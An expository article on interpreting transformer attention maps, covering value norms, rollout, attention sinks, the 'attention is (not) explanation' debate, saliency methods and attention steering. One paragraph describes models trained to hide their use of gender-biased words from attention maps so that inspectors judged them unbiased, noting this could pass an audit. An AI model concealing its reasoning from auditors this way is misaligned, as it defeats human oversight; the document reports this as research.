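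Searching for successor heads by their maps can go wrong. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) looked for the usual pattern, strong attention to the current item, in three models that continue such sequences about equally well. The best candidates in OLMo and OLMoE put at least 78 per cent of their attention on that item, but the best candidate in Pythia put 7 per cent there and 91 per cent on the token before it.

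Vig gives an example closer to questions of style and character. When "She" followed the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question", one GPT-2 head attended strongly from "She" to "nurse". When "He" followed instead, the head attended more to "doctor". Vig suggested that the head might be a source of gender bias. That is a reasonable guess from the map, but the map doesn't show how much the head contributed to the next word.

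### Attention weight times value vector

An attention map shows a head's attention weights but not the value vectors they multiply. Suppose one token has an attention weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.05, while another has a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 3. The first token looks four times as important on the map, but its contribution has a length of only 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. The second token's contribution has a length of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which is fifteen times as long.

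In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed drawing the map with the length of each weighted vector instead of its attention weight. They measured the length after the head had converted the vector into the form it adds to the activation. They applied this method to BERT, using 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads gave very high attention weights to full stops, commas and the marker that separates two passages, but that changing the attention to that marker barely affected the model's predictions.

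The new maps explained this. Heads that attended strongly to the marker tended to have a short vector for it (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the short vector offset the high attention weight and little information moved. Kobayashi and colleagues took this as support for an earlier suggestion that a head attends to the marker when it has nothing to add. They also found that common words had shorter vectors than rare ones, though the attention weights of the two groups did not differ.

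These norm-weighted maps are better evidence of what a head passes on, but a long contribution can still have little influence. Contributions pointing in opposite directions cancel, and some contributions make no difference to the choice at hand. In the toy vocabulary, adding (3, 0) to the final activation raises "good" and "exquisite" by three logits each and leaves the gap between them unchanged, while adding the much shorter (0, −0.5) brings "exquisite" one logit closer to "good".

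### Tokens that have already mixed

The edges of an attention map are labeled with words, but a head in layer 20 operates on activations. By that layer, the activation at "food" also contains information from "The" and, in a longer text, from everything before it.

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) tested whether attention weights show which words a model's prediction depends on. They trained a six-layer model to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets", where the verb must agree with "key". They then blanked out the words one at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed. In the first layer, the attention weights ranked the words in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.69. The correlation was between −0.11 and 0.10 in layers two to four, and had risen only to 0.29 by the sixth.

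Their remedy, attention rollout, traces the mixing back to the original tokens. It treats each layer as half attention and half the old activation, since a layer adds to what is already there, and multiplies the resulting matrices together. Suppose the map above is the first layer, and in the second layer "was" attends entirely to "food". After the first layer, "food" is 37 per cent "The" and 63 per cent itself, and "was" is 4 per cent "The", 33 per cent "food" and 62 per cent itself. The second layer averages the two, so "was" becomes 21 per cent "The", 48 per cent "food" and 31 per cent itself, although the second layer's map alone shows 100 per cent "food".

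Rollout's correlation with the blanking test rose with each layer, reaching 0.71 in the last. Rollout did much less well on a larger model that classified the sentiment of sentences, where neither it nor raw attention agreed much with another measure of importance. Abnar and Zuidema also warned that in models that generate text from left to right, rollout favours early tokens unless one corrects for this.

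The half-and-half assumption can go badly wrong in a deep model. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) applied rollout to the 24 layers of DINOv2-L, an image model. In the rollout result, every image patch ends up with nearly the same mixture, so the model should be unable to tell the patches apart. But the model works well at tasks that require telling them apart, such as labelling each pixel of a picture. Whatever keeps the patches distinct must be in what rollout omits: the value vectors, the rescaling of activations between steps, the model's own balance between old and new, and the MLPs.

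### The MLPs

An attention map shows only token pairs, so it leaves out the MLPs (also called feed-forward layers), which move no information between tokens. Two models could have identical attention maps for "The food was", yet one could continue with "yummy" and the other with "exquisite" because their MLPs transform the attention output differently.

In real models, the MLPs matter even for abilities that people credit to attention. In the smallest model in *Reading Without a Reader*, switching off the best induction head lowered the score for copying from context by 1.41, while switching off the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. The paper therefore claims only that the heads play a causal part in the copying, not that they matter more than the MLPs. Researchers can extend an attention map to include some of the MLPs' effect. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through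 the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) builds on the norm-weighted method to show how the MLPs alter the mixture at each token, but ordinary viewers do not display this.

### Why so much attention goes to the first token

An attention map of a language model usually has a dark stripe down its first column because the first token attracts a lot of attention. Researchers call a token an attention sink if it attracts attention largely regardless of its content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token often gets the highest attention weight in 98 per cent of heads.

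Which token comes first hardly affects how much attention it gets. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, ran the small GPT-2 on 300 texts from film reviews, maths problems and computer code. In the layers they measured, later tokens gave the first position 56 per cent of their attention on average. Blanking out the word in that position did not change this figure. Replacing the numbers that encode "position one" with those for "position two" cut it to 2 per cent.

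Sinks arise partly because the softmax forces a head's attention weights to sum to one, even when the head has nothing useful to add. Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that a sink is unavoidable for one simple task. The head must output the average of the earlier tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero at every other position. If it gave much of its attention to ordinary tokens at a non-trigger position, it could output zero only if their value vectors were close to zero, and then it could not output their average when the trigger appeared. At non-trigger positions, the head therefore has to attend to the opening token, which has no content in this task.

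The proof covers a simplified task, and for models with several layers it guarantees only that a sink appears somewhere in the model. But some real attention heads behave this way. One in Google's Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the opening token. Ran-Milo also showed that attention whose weights need not sum to one can solve the task without a sink.

That explains why a head needs somewhere to put its spare attention, but not why the first token so often gets it. Two studies trace this to the rule that a token cannot attend to later ones. The first token can attend only to itself, so its value vector passes through unmixed, while every later token receives an average of its own and earlier tokens' value vectors. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) forced the sixteenth token to attend only to itself. In Llama 2, the share of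 heads with a sink at that token rose from under 1 per cent to 84 per cent. The share also rose in four other models, though in Mistral only from 4 to 15 per cent.

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces how the first token becomes a sink in Llama 2. Attention averages each later token's vector with those of earlier tokens, which evens out its entries. The first token attends only to itself, so its entries stay more uneven. A few unusually strong units in an early MLP respond to this unevenness by greatly enlarging a handful of entries in the token's activation, and those entries then dominate the attention scores in the following layers. When Li and colleagues increased the unevenness at another token, that token became a sink, but lengthening its vector by the same factor did not make it one.

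The accounts of how sinks form do not combine into one mechanism that holds for every model. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel found that the sink in GPT-2 depends on its position numbers, its first MLP and a constant that each head adds to its queries, but other models have sinks without one or another of these. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, could suppress sinks without making a model worse at predicting text. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that simply removing the normalisation behind sinks harms a model, but that giving heads another way to turn down their output, such as a gate, does not. Sinks probably serve a useful function that other designs can provide differently.

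A sink also begins before it is visible on an attention map. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) found a change in the activations two or three layers before the sink appears. Editing the activations at that stage weakened the sink in two models and strengthened it in a third.

### Removing a sink from the map

If a sink only holds spare attention, removing it should change the map a lot and the answers very little. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October on ten models that answer questions about images. These models cut the image into patches and treat each patch as a token, and people often read their attention maps as a record of where the model looked. In seven of the ten models, a few patches unrelated to the question received between a quarter and four fifths of all the attention that went to the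 image.

The researchers found that the keys of these patches pointed the same way as the key of the sink in the text. They then edited only that component of the keys and left the queries and value vectors alone. In the four models where this worked cleanly, the largest share of the image's attention going to any one patch fell from 24 to 57 per cent before the edit to 2 to 5 per cent after it. The most-attended patch never lay on the object in question before the edit, but it did in 16 to 72 per cent of images afterwards, depending on the model.

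The answers hardly changed, and accuracy shifted by at most three points. The sinks had held 29 to 77 per cent of the attention on the image in the layer where they were strongest, but they supplied only 3 to 16 per cent of the length of the attention output because their value vectors were small. The attention they lost went back to the sink in the text. The object gained none, and ranked first only because the sinks no longer outranked it. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) had already reported in *See What You Are Told* that removing such patches had little effect on a model's performance.

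The Gemma 4 models were an exception. Their patch sinks had value vectors of ordinary size, and the models used them. The edit failed to clear their maps and changed their output more. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found a similar split within single models that process only images. Some sinks had value vectors close to zero, while others sent the same substantial vector to every patch. Both kinds appear as vertical stripes on an attention map, so telling them apart requires looking at the value vectors.

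A cleaned map can still be useful. Zhang and colleagues used the maps to decide which part of an image to enlarge for a second look. In one model, the enlarged region missed the object 78 per cent of the time with the original map and 10 per cent with the cleaned one.

### Reading the map of a persona prompt

Suppose someone tells a model "You are a retired ship's cook", asks about a restaurant and gets a reply that mentions the galley. An attention map shows that one head gave "cook" a weight of 0.6 just before the model wrote "galley". They can conclude that this head had a direct route from that position to the reply, and that it gave "cook" more attention than any other token. If another head gave "cook" a weight of zero, that head took nothing directly from that position at that step.

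If the persona is a retired ship's cook, a high attention weight on "cook" doesn't show that the persona produced "galley". The value vector at "cook" may have been close to zero, and the head's input there already included information from "retired" and "ship's". A weight of zero doesn't show that the persona was irrelevant either, because an earlier layer may have copied information about it to a later token. A dark column under the first word of the prompt is probably an attention sink, which would also appear if the prompt described a lawyer.

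Research on personas suggests that attention matters, but that finding where it matters takes more than looking at an attention map. *As X, Do Y* (2026) removed the persona description from prompts and inserted, at the end of the prompt, the activation that the description had produced there. This brought the model's next ten tokens only slightly closer to what it wrote with the full prompt, so longer replies depend on attending back to the persona's words.

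*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) swapped activations between prompts that named different identities. It found that early MLPs process the identity and that attention heads in the middle layers then use it. The study examined attention maps only after the swaps had identified eight influential heads, and it took the value vectors into account when reading those heads' maps.

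A model's reply can also focus on part of a page without attending to it directly. *Persona Lenses* (2026) compared ways of making a model that views web pages dwell on the sections that would interest its persona. In a version with four billion weights, one method kept more than half of its effect after the researchers blocked all direct attention from the reply to the relevant section.

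## The dispute over whether attention weights explain predictions

By 2019, researchers often showed an attention map beside a model's decision and treated the most highlighted words as the reason for it. If a model judged a film review negative and the map highlighted "waste", most readers would conclude that the word had caused that judgment. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, quoted an earlier paper's summary of this view: "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". Wallace had presented attention that way himself. As far as he and Jain knew, nobody had tested whether the words with high attention weights were responsible for the output.

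The models in the dispute were small classifiers and question-answering systems. Most contained a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text one word at a time in both directions, keeping a running summary, so the activation at each word depends on the whole text. A single attention layer gives each word a weight, and a final step turns the weighted sum of the activations into a prediction. With one layer, one head and one prediction, the attention map can be shown as a single row of words shaded by weight.

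### Jain and Wallace's two premises

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters. Weights that give a different explanation should also lead to a different prediction.

For the agreement test they used two other measures. The gradient shows how much the output moves when the numbers representing a word change very slightly. Leave-one-out deletes a word and records the change in the output. They compared two rankings of the words using Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A score of 1 is full agreement and 0 is no relation. A score of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70 per cent of pairs.

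They trained models on ten collections of text, including film reviews, hospital notes, news stories with questions, and pairs of sentences in which the second may or may not follow from the first. They also trained a simpler "averaging" model, in which each word's activation depends on that word alone. Some of the average scores were:

| Task | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, averaging model |
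|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Posts about hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hospital notes, diabetes or not | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN stories | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

In the BiLSTM models, the average correlation between attention and either the gradient or leave-one-out measure was at most 0.47 on every task. The two measures agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention, except on the sentence pairs. Jain and Wallace did not treat either measure as the truth, and they admitted that a long tail of irrelevant words could lower the correlations. But the same noise should also have lowered them for the averaging model, and it did not.

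To test the second premise, they shuffled each text's attention weights among its words 100 times and recalculated only the final step. In many cases the prediction barely changed, even when one word had held most of the attention. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), and found very different weights for many texts. In one film review, the model's attention was concentrated on "waste". Alternative weights concentrated on "was" gave the same result, a 1 per cent chance that the review was positive, so the two sets of weights cannot both identify the word responsible.

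The notes of patients the model judged diabetic were an exception. The predictions for these notes seem to have depended on a few telltale words, and moving attention away from those words changed the predictions.

A toy example shows why moving attention can matter so little. Suppose the review is "what a waste", with attention weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, and the final step multiplies the evidence at each word by its weight and adds up. A total of s gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)) that the review is positive. Swapping the weights of "what" and "waste" has a large effect in one kind of model and almost none in the other:

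| | Evidence at "what" | at "a" | at "waste" | Positive, original weights | Positive, swapped weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word read alone | 0 | 0 | −6 | 1.5% | 23% |
| After a BiLSTM has mixed the words | −4.1 | −4.0 | −4.3 | 1.4% | 1.6% |

In the lower row, every activation already contains the verdict, so it makes little difference which ones the model attends to. Jain and Wallace suspected something similar, and warned against drawing attention weights as a heatmap over the original words when the weights apply to activations that also contain information from neighbouring words.

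### Removing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), working independently, used an easier test of attention weights in *Is Attention Interpretable?*. The weights only had to identify the important inputs to the attention layer, whatever information those inputs contained, rather than the important words of the original text. The models sorted questions by topic or predicted the rating that accompanied a review. Some attended to words directly, and others attended to words within each sentence and then to whole sentences. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights in the last attention layer to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the model's decision changed.

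Removing the largest attention weight nearly always affected the output more than removing a random one. When it didn't, the two weights were usually close in size. This suggested that attention was informative, but in 84 to 90 per cent of documents neither removal changed the decision, even though the sentence-level models typically attended over ten sentences or fewer.

They then removed weights one after another, from the largest down, until the decision changed. If attention ranked importance well, few removals should be enough. They also removed weights in random order and in order of the gradient, which measures how strongly the decision responds to a small change in each weight. The attention order needed fewer removals than the random order, but the gradient order often needed fewer still. In every model that mixed information between words before attention, the gradient order needed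 fewer removals than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Models that attended to hundreds of words often kept their decision until most of the weights had been removed, so the few words with the largest weights could not have been the reason for it.

Mixing of information between words also explains part of this result. When Serrano and Smith replaced the recurrent network with one that mixed each word only with its nearest neighbours, decisions changed after far fewer removals. With no mixing, decisions changed even sooner, and attention ranked the inputs about as well as the gradient did, or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and should not be used to justify a decision.

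### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the agreement tests convincing but objected to the experiments with alternative weights.

A trained model computes its attention weights from its activations, using a component trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any single model would attend in those ways. They had conceded that the trained attention layer might be unlikely to produce their alternatives. Alternative weights are also easy to find because the film reviews in their collection average 179 words and the model reduces each review to one number, which many sets of weights will produce. The existence of other explanations does not make the one based on the model's own weights false, and Wiegreffe and Pinter held that attention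 provides "an explanation; not the explanation".

They proposed four tests, which they ran on the classification tasks.

In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained each model with every word's weight fixed at the same value. They compared F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct, and have a maximum of 1. Equal weights lowered the score by less than 0.01 on the two news collections and on single sentences from film reviews, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes. Where attention adds nothing, it is no surprise that shuffling the weights changes nothing. They write that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and they dropped the news collections from the later tests.

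"Attention is not not Explanation" reports training the same model eight times from different random starting numbers to see how much the attention weights varied by chance. They varied little on sentences from film reviews but a lot on notes from patients without diabetes, which makes the extreme alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those notes less striking. However, this variation also weakens the case for attention as an explanation, because weights that change with the starting numbers are a shaky account of why the model decides as it does.

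**A whole model trained to disagree.** Instead of choosing new weights text by text, they trained a second model to make the same predictions as the original with different attention. Training minimised

loss = change in the prediction − λ × difference in attention

where a larger λ pushes the attention further from the original. Such models exist. They matched the original's F1 scores while their attention differed by at least 0.4 on a scale that ends at 0.69, where two maps have no words in common. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that this should worry anyone who looks to attention for the one true account. But the differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had reached by adjusting each text on its own.

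They also built a simple diagnostic model that sees each word on its own, without its neighbours, and forced it to use attention weights taken from elsewhere. They reasoned that weights marking informative words should help even a model that cannot read context.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
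| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to disagree | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model more than weights it learned itself. The disagreeing model's weights did much worse than the original weights on three of the four tasks, and worse even than equal weights on the two film-review tasks. Yet the disagreeing BiLSTM, using those same weights, was as accurate as the original on the full film reviews (0.905 against 0.902). The toy review suggests why. If all the attention goes to "what", a model that mixes information across words still gets a total of −4.1 and calls the review negative, but a model that reads each word alone gets 0 and can only guess. The exception was the fourth task, Anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to a few indicative words that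 are hard to replace, and the disagreeing model's attention had stayed closer to the original there.

The diagnostic shows that training shifts attention towards words that carry information about the answer. It does not show that the BiLSTM relied on those words for a particular prediction, since the evidence comes from a different model. A list of emotive words would probably help the simple model too, but it would not explain the BiLSTM's predictions.

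### A possible account, the only account or a useful clue

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Wiegreffe and Pinter defended attention as a possible account of a prediction. In a weak sense it has to be one, because the model did multiply its activations by those weights. They also pointed out that if an explanation only has to be plausible, rival explanations are no objection to it, and the way to evaluate it is to ask people. Neither they nor Jain and Wallace did this.

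Jain and Wallace showed that different attention patterns often give nearly the same prediction, so the pattern cannot be identified from the prediction. People who say that a model called a review negative "because it attended to 'waste'" usually mean that it would have decided otherwise if it had attended elsewhere. James Woodward's account of causal explanation also requires this dependence, which many of these models lack. Wiegreffe and Pinter were right that no trained model would produce the shuffled weights Jain and Wallace tested. Still, the final step of the real model gave almost the same answer when it received those weights, so the answer did not depend much on where the attention went.

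The evidence is more favorable to attention as a clue, since a clue can be useful to different degrees. Serrano and Smith found that attention ranked inputs better than chance, and the diagnostic model did better with the original weights than with any others on three of the four tasks. A clue that is sometimes wrong can still be useful if people check it before relying on it.

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Pruthi and colleagues (2020), who trained models on data with a gender bias and penalised them for attending to words such as pronouns. The models still used those words, but the attention maps no longer showed it, and people who inspected the maps thought the models were unbiased. A company could use the same training to pass an audit.

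### Measuring the importance of the input directly

Bastings and Filippova (2020) argued in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that the field was debating the wrong tool. Most papers examined which input words mattered most to a prediction, and the explanation was usually for a developer, who needs it to be faithful more than plausible. Saliency methods already measured this, so the two argued that there was no good case for using attention just because it supplies one number per word. Critics had tested attention by comparing it with gradients, and it is unclear why anyone who trusts gradients enough for that would not use them directly.

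The simplest saliency methods multiply a gradient by the input. Suppose a model's score is 3a + 0.5b, where a = 0.1 represents one word and b = 4 another. The score is more sensitive to a, whose gradient is 3, but a contributes only 0.3 while b contributes 2. Bastings and Filippova therefore distinguish sensitivity, how much the score responds to a change in an input, from saliency, how much the input contributes to the score.

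Gradients miss a word's contribution when the score has levelled off. If the score equals the input up to 1 and then stays at 1, an input of 2 has a gradient of zero, even though removing the word would lower the score from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient between 0 and 2, which gives 0.5, and multiplying by 2, which gives the correct contribution of 1. Other methods pass the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, or delete words and measure how the score changes.

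The main advantage of methods such as computing gradients and blanking out words is that they usually follow the whole calculation from the input words to the output, while attention weights describe one step in the middle, after the model has mixed information from different words. Computing a gradient takes only about one line of code and one extra pass through the model. For the persona prompt "You are a retired ship's cook", the direct approach is to blank out "retired", "ship's" and "cook" in turn and record how the probability of "galley" changes.

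Bastings and Filippova acknowledged that saliency methods have limits. When a method blanks out a word, the model may react to the gap itself. Some methods give unreliable results, and one score per word is an explanation only in a narrow sense because it cannot show, for example, that two words matter only in combination. They also considered it reasonable to study what attention does inside a model and to use attention maps for other goals. One study they cite trained attention on human judgments and found that the resulting maps helped people finish a task faster.

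### How the answer depends on the task

Bibal and colleagues reviewed the papers that had built on both sides and found that researchers often didn't cite each other and tested different tasks on different models. The clearest pattern they found was a difference between tasks. Vashishth and colleagues (2019) had distinguished tasks with a single text, such as judging a review, from tasks in which the model relates one text to another, such as translating or checking whether one sentence follows from the other. When a recurrent network reads a single text, attention mostly scales each word's contribution up or down, and changing the weights has little effect. With two texts, changing the learned weights damages performance considerably, and attention looks more like an explanation.

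Jain and Wallace's own results support this only in part. Shuffling attention over the CNN stories was much more likely to change the answer, as Wiegreffe and Pinter noted. But the agreement between attention and the gradient was only 0.20 there, lower than for film reviews. So attention can strongly affect an answer even when its weights don't rank the words by importance. Even in translation, where researchers first drew attention maps, Bastings and Filippova report that saliency methods match words to their translations better than attention does.

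Neely and colleagues (2021) also challenged a premise that the two original papers shared, that a good explanation should agree with other explanation methods. They compared several methods with one another and with attention, found only slight agreement among any of them, and concluded that agreement should not be a test of an explanation at all. This weakens the evidence from Jain and Wallace's correlations, but not the evidence from removing or shuffling weights, which does not depend on comparison with a second method.

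Other work in the review supports the idea that mixing is the cause. Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) repeated the shuffling and again found that it hardly changed the output. They then trained recurrent models to keep the activations of different words more distinct, which made attention both more faithful and more plausible. Bibal and colleagues considered two other approaches more promising. One is to isolate "effective attention", the part of a transformer's attention weights that really affects the output. The other is to train attention to match the words that people mark as important. Several studies found that this training also improved accuracy, but while it makes attention more plausible, it does not necessarily make it more faithful.

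The dispute continued after the models it began with fell out of use. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) states that neither side has definitive theoretical support. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a system that predicts which laws apply to a legal case. The paper agrees with Wiegreffe and Pinter and tests the claim by removing the sentences with the most attention to see whether the prediction changes.

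### From recurrent classifiers to today's models

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) redirected attention inside generative models. They note that the earlier studies mostly concerned classifiers. Some of the arguments in the dispute depend on the models being classifiers.

The finding that a model may not need attention applies to BiLSTMs but not to transformers. A BiLSTM can carry information between words without attention, so giving every word equal attention weight reduces performance only slightly. A transformer needs attention because it has no other way to move information between tokens. An individual head may still be unnecessary, though, and an attention map usually shows a single head.

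The tasks also partly explain why changing the attention weights had little effect. A classifier with two possible answers will often give the same answer even after a large change to the weights. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and Serrano and Smith warned that in such a task almost any change might alter the top choice. For a language model, it is therefore better to measure how much the probabilities change.

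Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights is harder to apply to transformers. In a one-layer classifier, they could change the attention weights and hold every activation fixed. Changing a head in layer 3 of a transformer alters the activations in layer 4, and so the attention weights there. Grimsley and colleagues (2020) argued that attention can never be a causal explanation because nobody can change it while holding the rest of the network constant. This claim seems too strong for one-layer classifiers, where Jain and Wallace did roughly what it rules out, but it describes a real difficulty in deep models.

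Mixed activations are a bigger problem in a transformer, which mixes information across tokens again in every layer. Value vectors and attention sinks also make its attention maps harder to interpret. The models studied in 2019 had no separate value vectors and multiplied the attention weights by the activations themselves.

### Tests on generative models

Recent tests on models that write text mostly find that raw attention is a poor guide by itself. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) examined heads that attended strongly to the words involved in choices such as the gender of a pronoun. The researchers set the attention in two of these heads to fixed values from 0.01 to 0.99. Accuracy did not rise significantly when they increased the attention, and did not drop when they cut it to almost nothing. They suspect that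 other heads attending to the same words have the same effect. If so, the attention map correctly shows which words the head attended to, but the translation would have been the same without that attention.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports an experiment closer to questions of style. The researchers gave a model "do not" instructions forbidding a certain word, and compared the cases in which it obeyed with those in which it used the word anyway. In the cases where it was most likely to fail, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1 per cent of the attention when the model failed and 1.2 per cent when it obeyed, while "do not" received 0.6 per cent either way. Attention averaged over all heads would therefore not have shown whether the instruction was going to work, though the average could hide one decisive head among many irrelevant ones.

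In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) compared attention with other measures of word importance on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They blanked out words at random, giving words that a measure rated as important a better chance of staying, and recorded how much of the model's original prediction survived. They also blanked out the important words to see how far the prediction shifted. Earlier versions of this test favoured measures that gave every word a high score, because those measures kept more words. On film reviews, random scores had kept 80 words on average and attention 17, so Huang and Chan adjusted the scores until every measure kept the same number.

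When the test kept the important words, attention from the last layer did about as well as the gradient methods and better than random scores (0.49 against 0.43 for one model and 0.46 against 0.37 for the other). When the test removed those words, attention did no better than random scores (0.77 against 0.78, and 0.51 against 0.50), and the gradient methods clearly beat random scores for only one of the two models. Most measures had an advantage over random scores only when the test kept or removed more than half the words. The case for Bastings and Filippova's advice to use saliency instead therefore looks less decisive for these models than for the classifiers. However, the last layer is a hard place to test attention because the activations are most mixed there.

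Attention weights are a better guide to predictions when researchers learn which heads to rely on. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) confirms that averaging over heads is unreliable. Its method removes some of the earlier tokens, measures the effect on what the model writes, and uses the results to learn how much each head's attention weights should count. It then uses attention weights alone to predict the effect of removing other tokens. The predictions matched those of methods that remove tokens many times, with far less computation. Using them to prune the less important parts of a text also improved a model's answers to questions about it.

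*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) does much the same for a model that reasons about images. For each stretch of reasoning and each image region, the method records the average attention in each of the model's 1,152 heads (32 layers of 36). It uses these averages to predict how much the output would change if the model could not attend to that region. The researchers took the averages only from cases in which the model answered correctly, so the predictions may be less reliable when the model is wrong, which is when a developer would most want an explanation.

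## Redirecting attention to change behaviour

Putting emphasis marks around an instruction can make a language model less likely to follow it. When Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) put asterisks around an instruction to answer in JSON, a data format, the share of LLaMA-7B's replies in valid JSON fell from 60 to 19 per cent. Their paper, *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, proposes attention steering instead. The user selects some tokens in the prompt, and software raises the attention weights on those tokens while the model runs, without changing the trained weights.

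### Adding a bias to the scores

Attention steering adds a number B, the bias, to a head's scores for the marked tokens just before the softmax:

$$a_j'=\frac{e^{s_j+b_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k+b_k}},\qquad b_j=B\ \text{for marked tokens, } 0\ \text{for the rest}$$

Since e^(s+B) equals e^B × e^s, the bias multiplies each marked token's term by m = e^B. Taking the finished attention weights, multiplying the marked ones by m and rescaling the whole row to sum to one gives exactly the same result. If the marked tokens held a share p of the head's attention, their new share is

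$$p'=\frac{mp}{mp+1-p}$$

Suppose an instruction holds 0.10 of the attention and m is 5, a bias of about 1.61. The instruction's 0.10 becomes 0.5 and the other tokens keep 0.9, for a total of 1.4. Rescaling gives the instruction 0.5/1.4, or about 0.36, and everything else 0.64. Multiplying by five therefore raises the instruction's share only 3.6 times, and every other token in the prompt loses 29 per cent of its weight. Proportions within each group stay the same, so a word in the instruction that had twice the weight of its neighbour still does.

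### Which heads, and how hard

Three methods use this formula with different settings. In selected heads, PASTA, from Zhang and colleagues, multiplies the weights of all unmarked tokens by 0.01, which is equivalent to multiplying the marked ones by 100. SpotLight, from *Spotlight Your Instructions* by Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), works in every head but acts only where the marked tokens have less than a target share of the attention. It then multiplies their weights by the target divided by the current share. InstABoost, from *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* by Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), adds one fixed bias in every head and layer, equivalent to a multiplier between 1 and 20.

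The formula shows how much these settings differ. The table gives the share of one head's attention that an instruction receives after steering, with a multiplier of 5 for InstABoost and the usual target of 10 per cent for SpotLight.

| Share before steering | PASTA, in a selected head | InstABoost | SpotLight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 9% | 9% |
| 10% | 92% | 36% | 10% |
| 30% | 98% | 68% | 30% |

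PASTA removes almost all of a head's attention to the rest of the prompt, so its results depend heavily on which heads it steers. Zhang and colleagues steered LLaMA-7B's heads one at a time on 1,000 examples from each of four tasks and kept those that ranked near the top on all four, which left between 25 and 86 of about a thousand heads. When they steered every head, the model did worse on the JSON task than with no steering. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) reports that the search takes about two hours for one model, and tests methods that choose heads in a minute or two.

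Steering the chosen heads raised LLaMA-7B's share of valid JSON from 60 to 97 per cent, and its success at replacing "she" and "he" with "they" from 72 to 96 per cent. When the search for heads left out the JSON task, the share of valid JSON was 88 per cent. In GPT-J, which has six billion weights, PASTA raised the share of valid JSON from 29 to 92 per cent, but the share of replies that also gave the right answer inside the JSON fell from 25 to 19 per cent. Steering more heads made LLaMA-7B follow the instruction more closely up to a point, after which its fluency and accuracy declined.

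PASTA did worse in later trials. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) reports that the recommended strength lowered performance on IFEval, a test of easily checked instructions such as word limits, though that trial chose the attention heads from only ten examples. *AI Steerability 360* (2026) found that a small Qwen model did best at a certain strength, above which both reply quality and instruction following declined.

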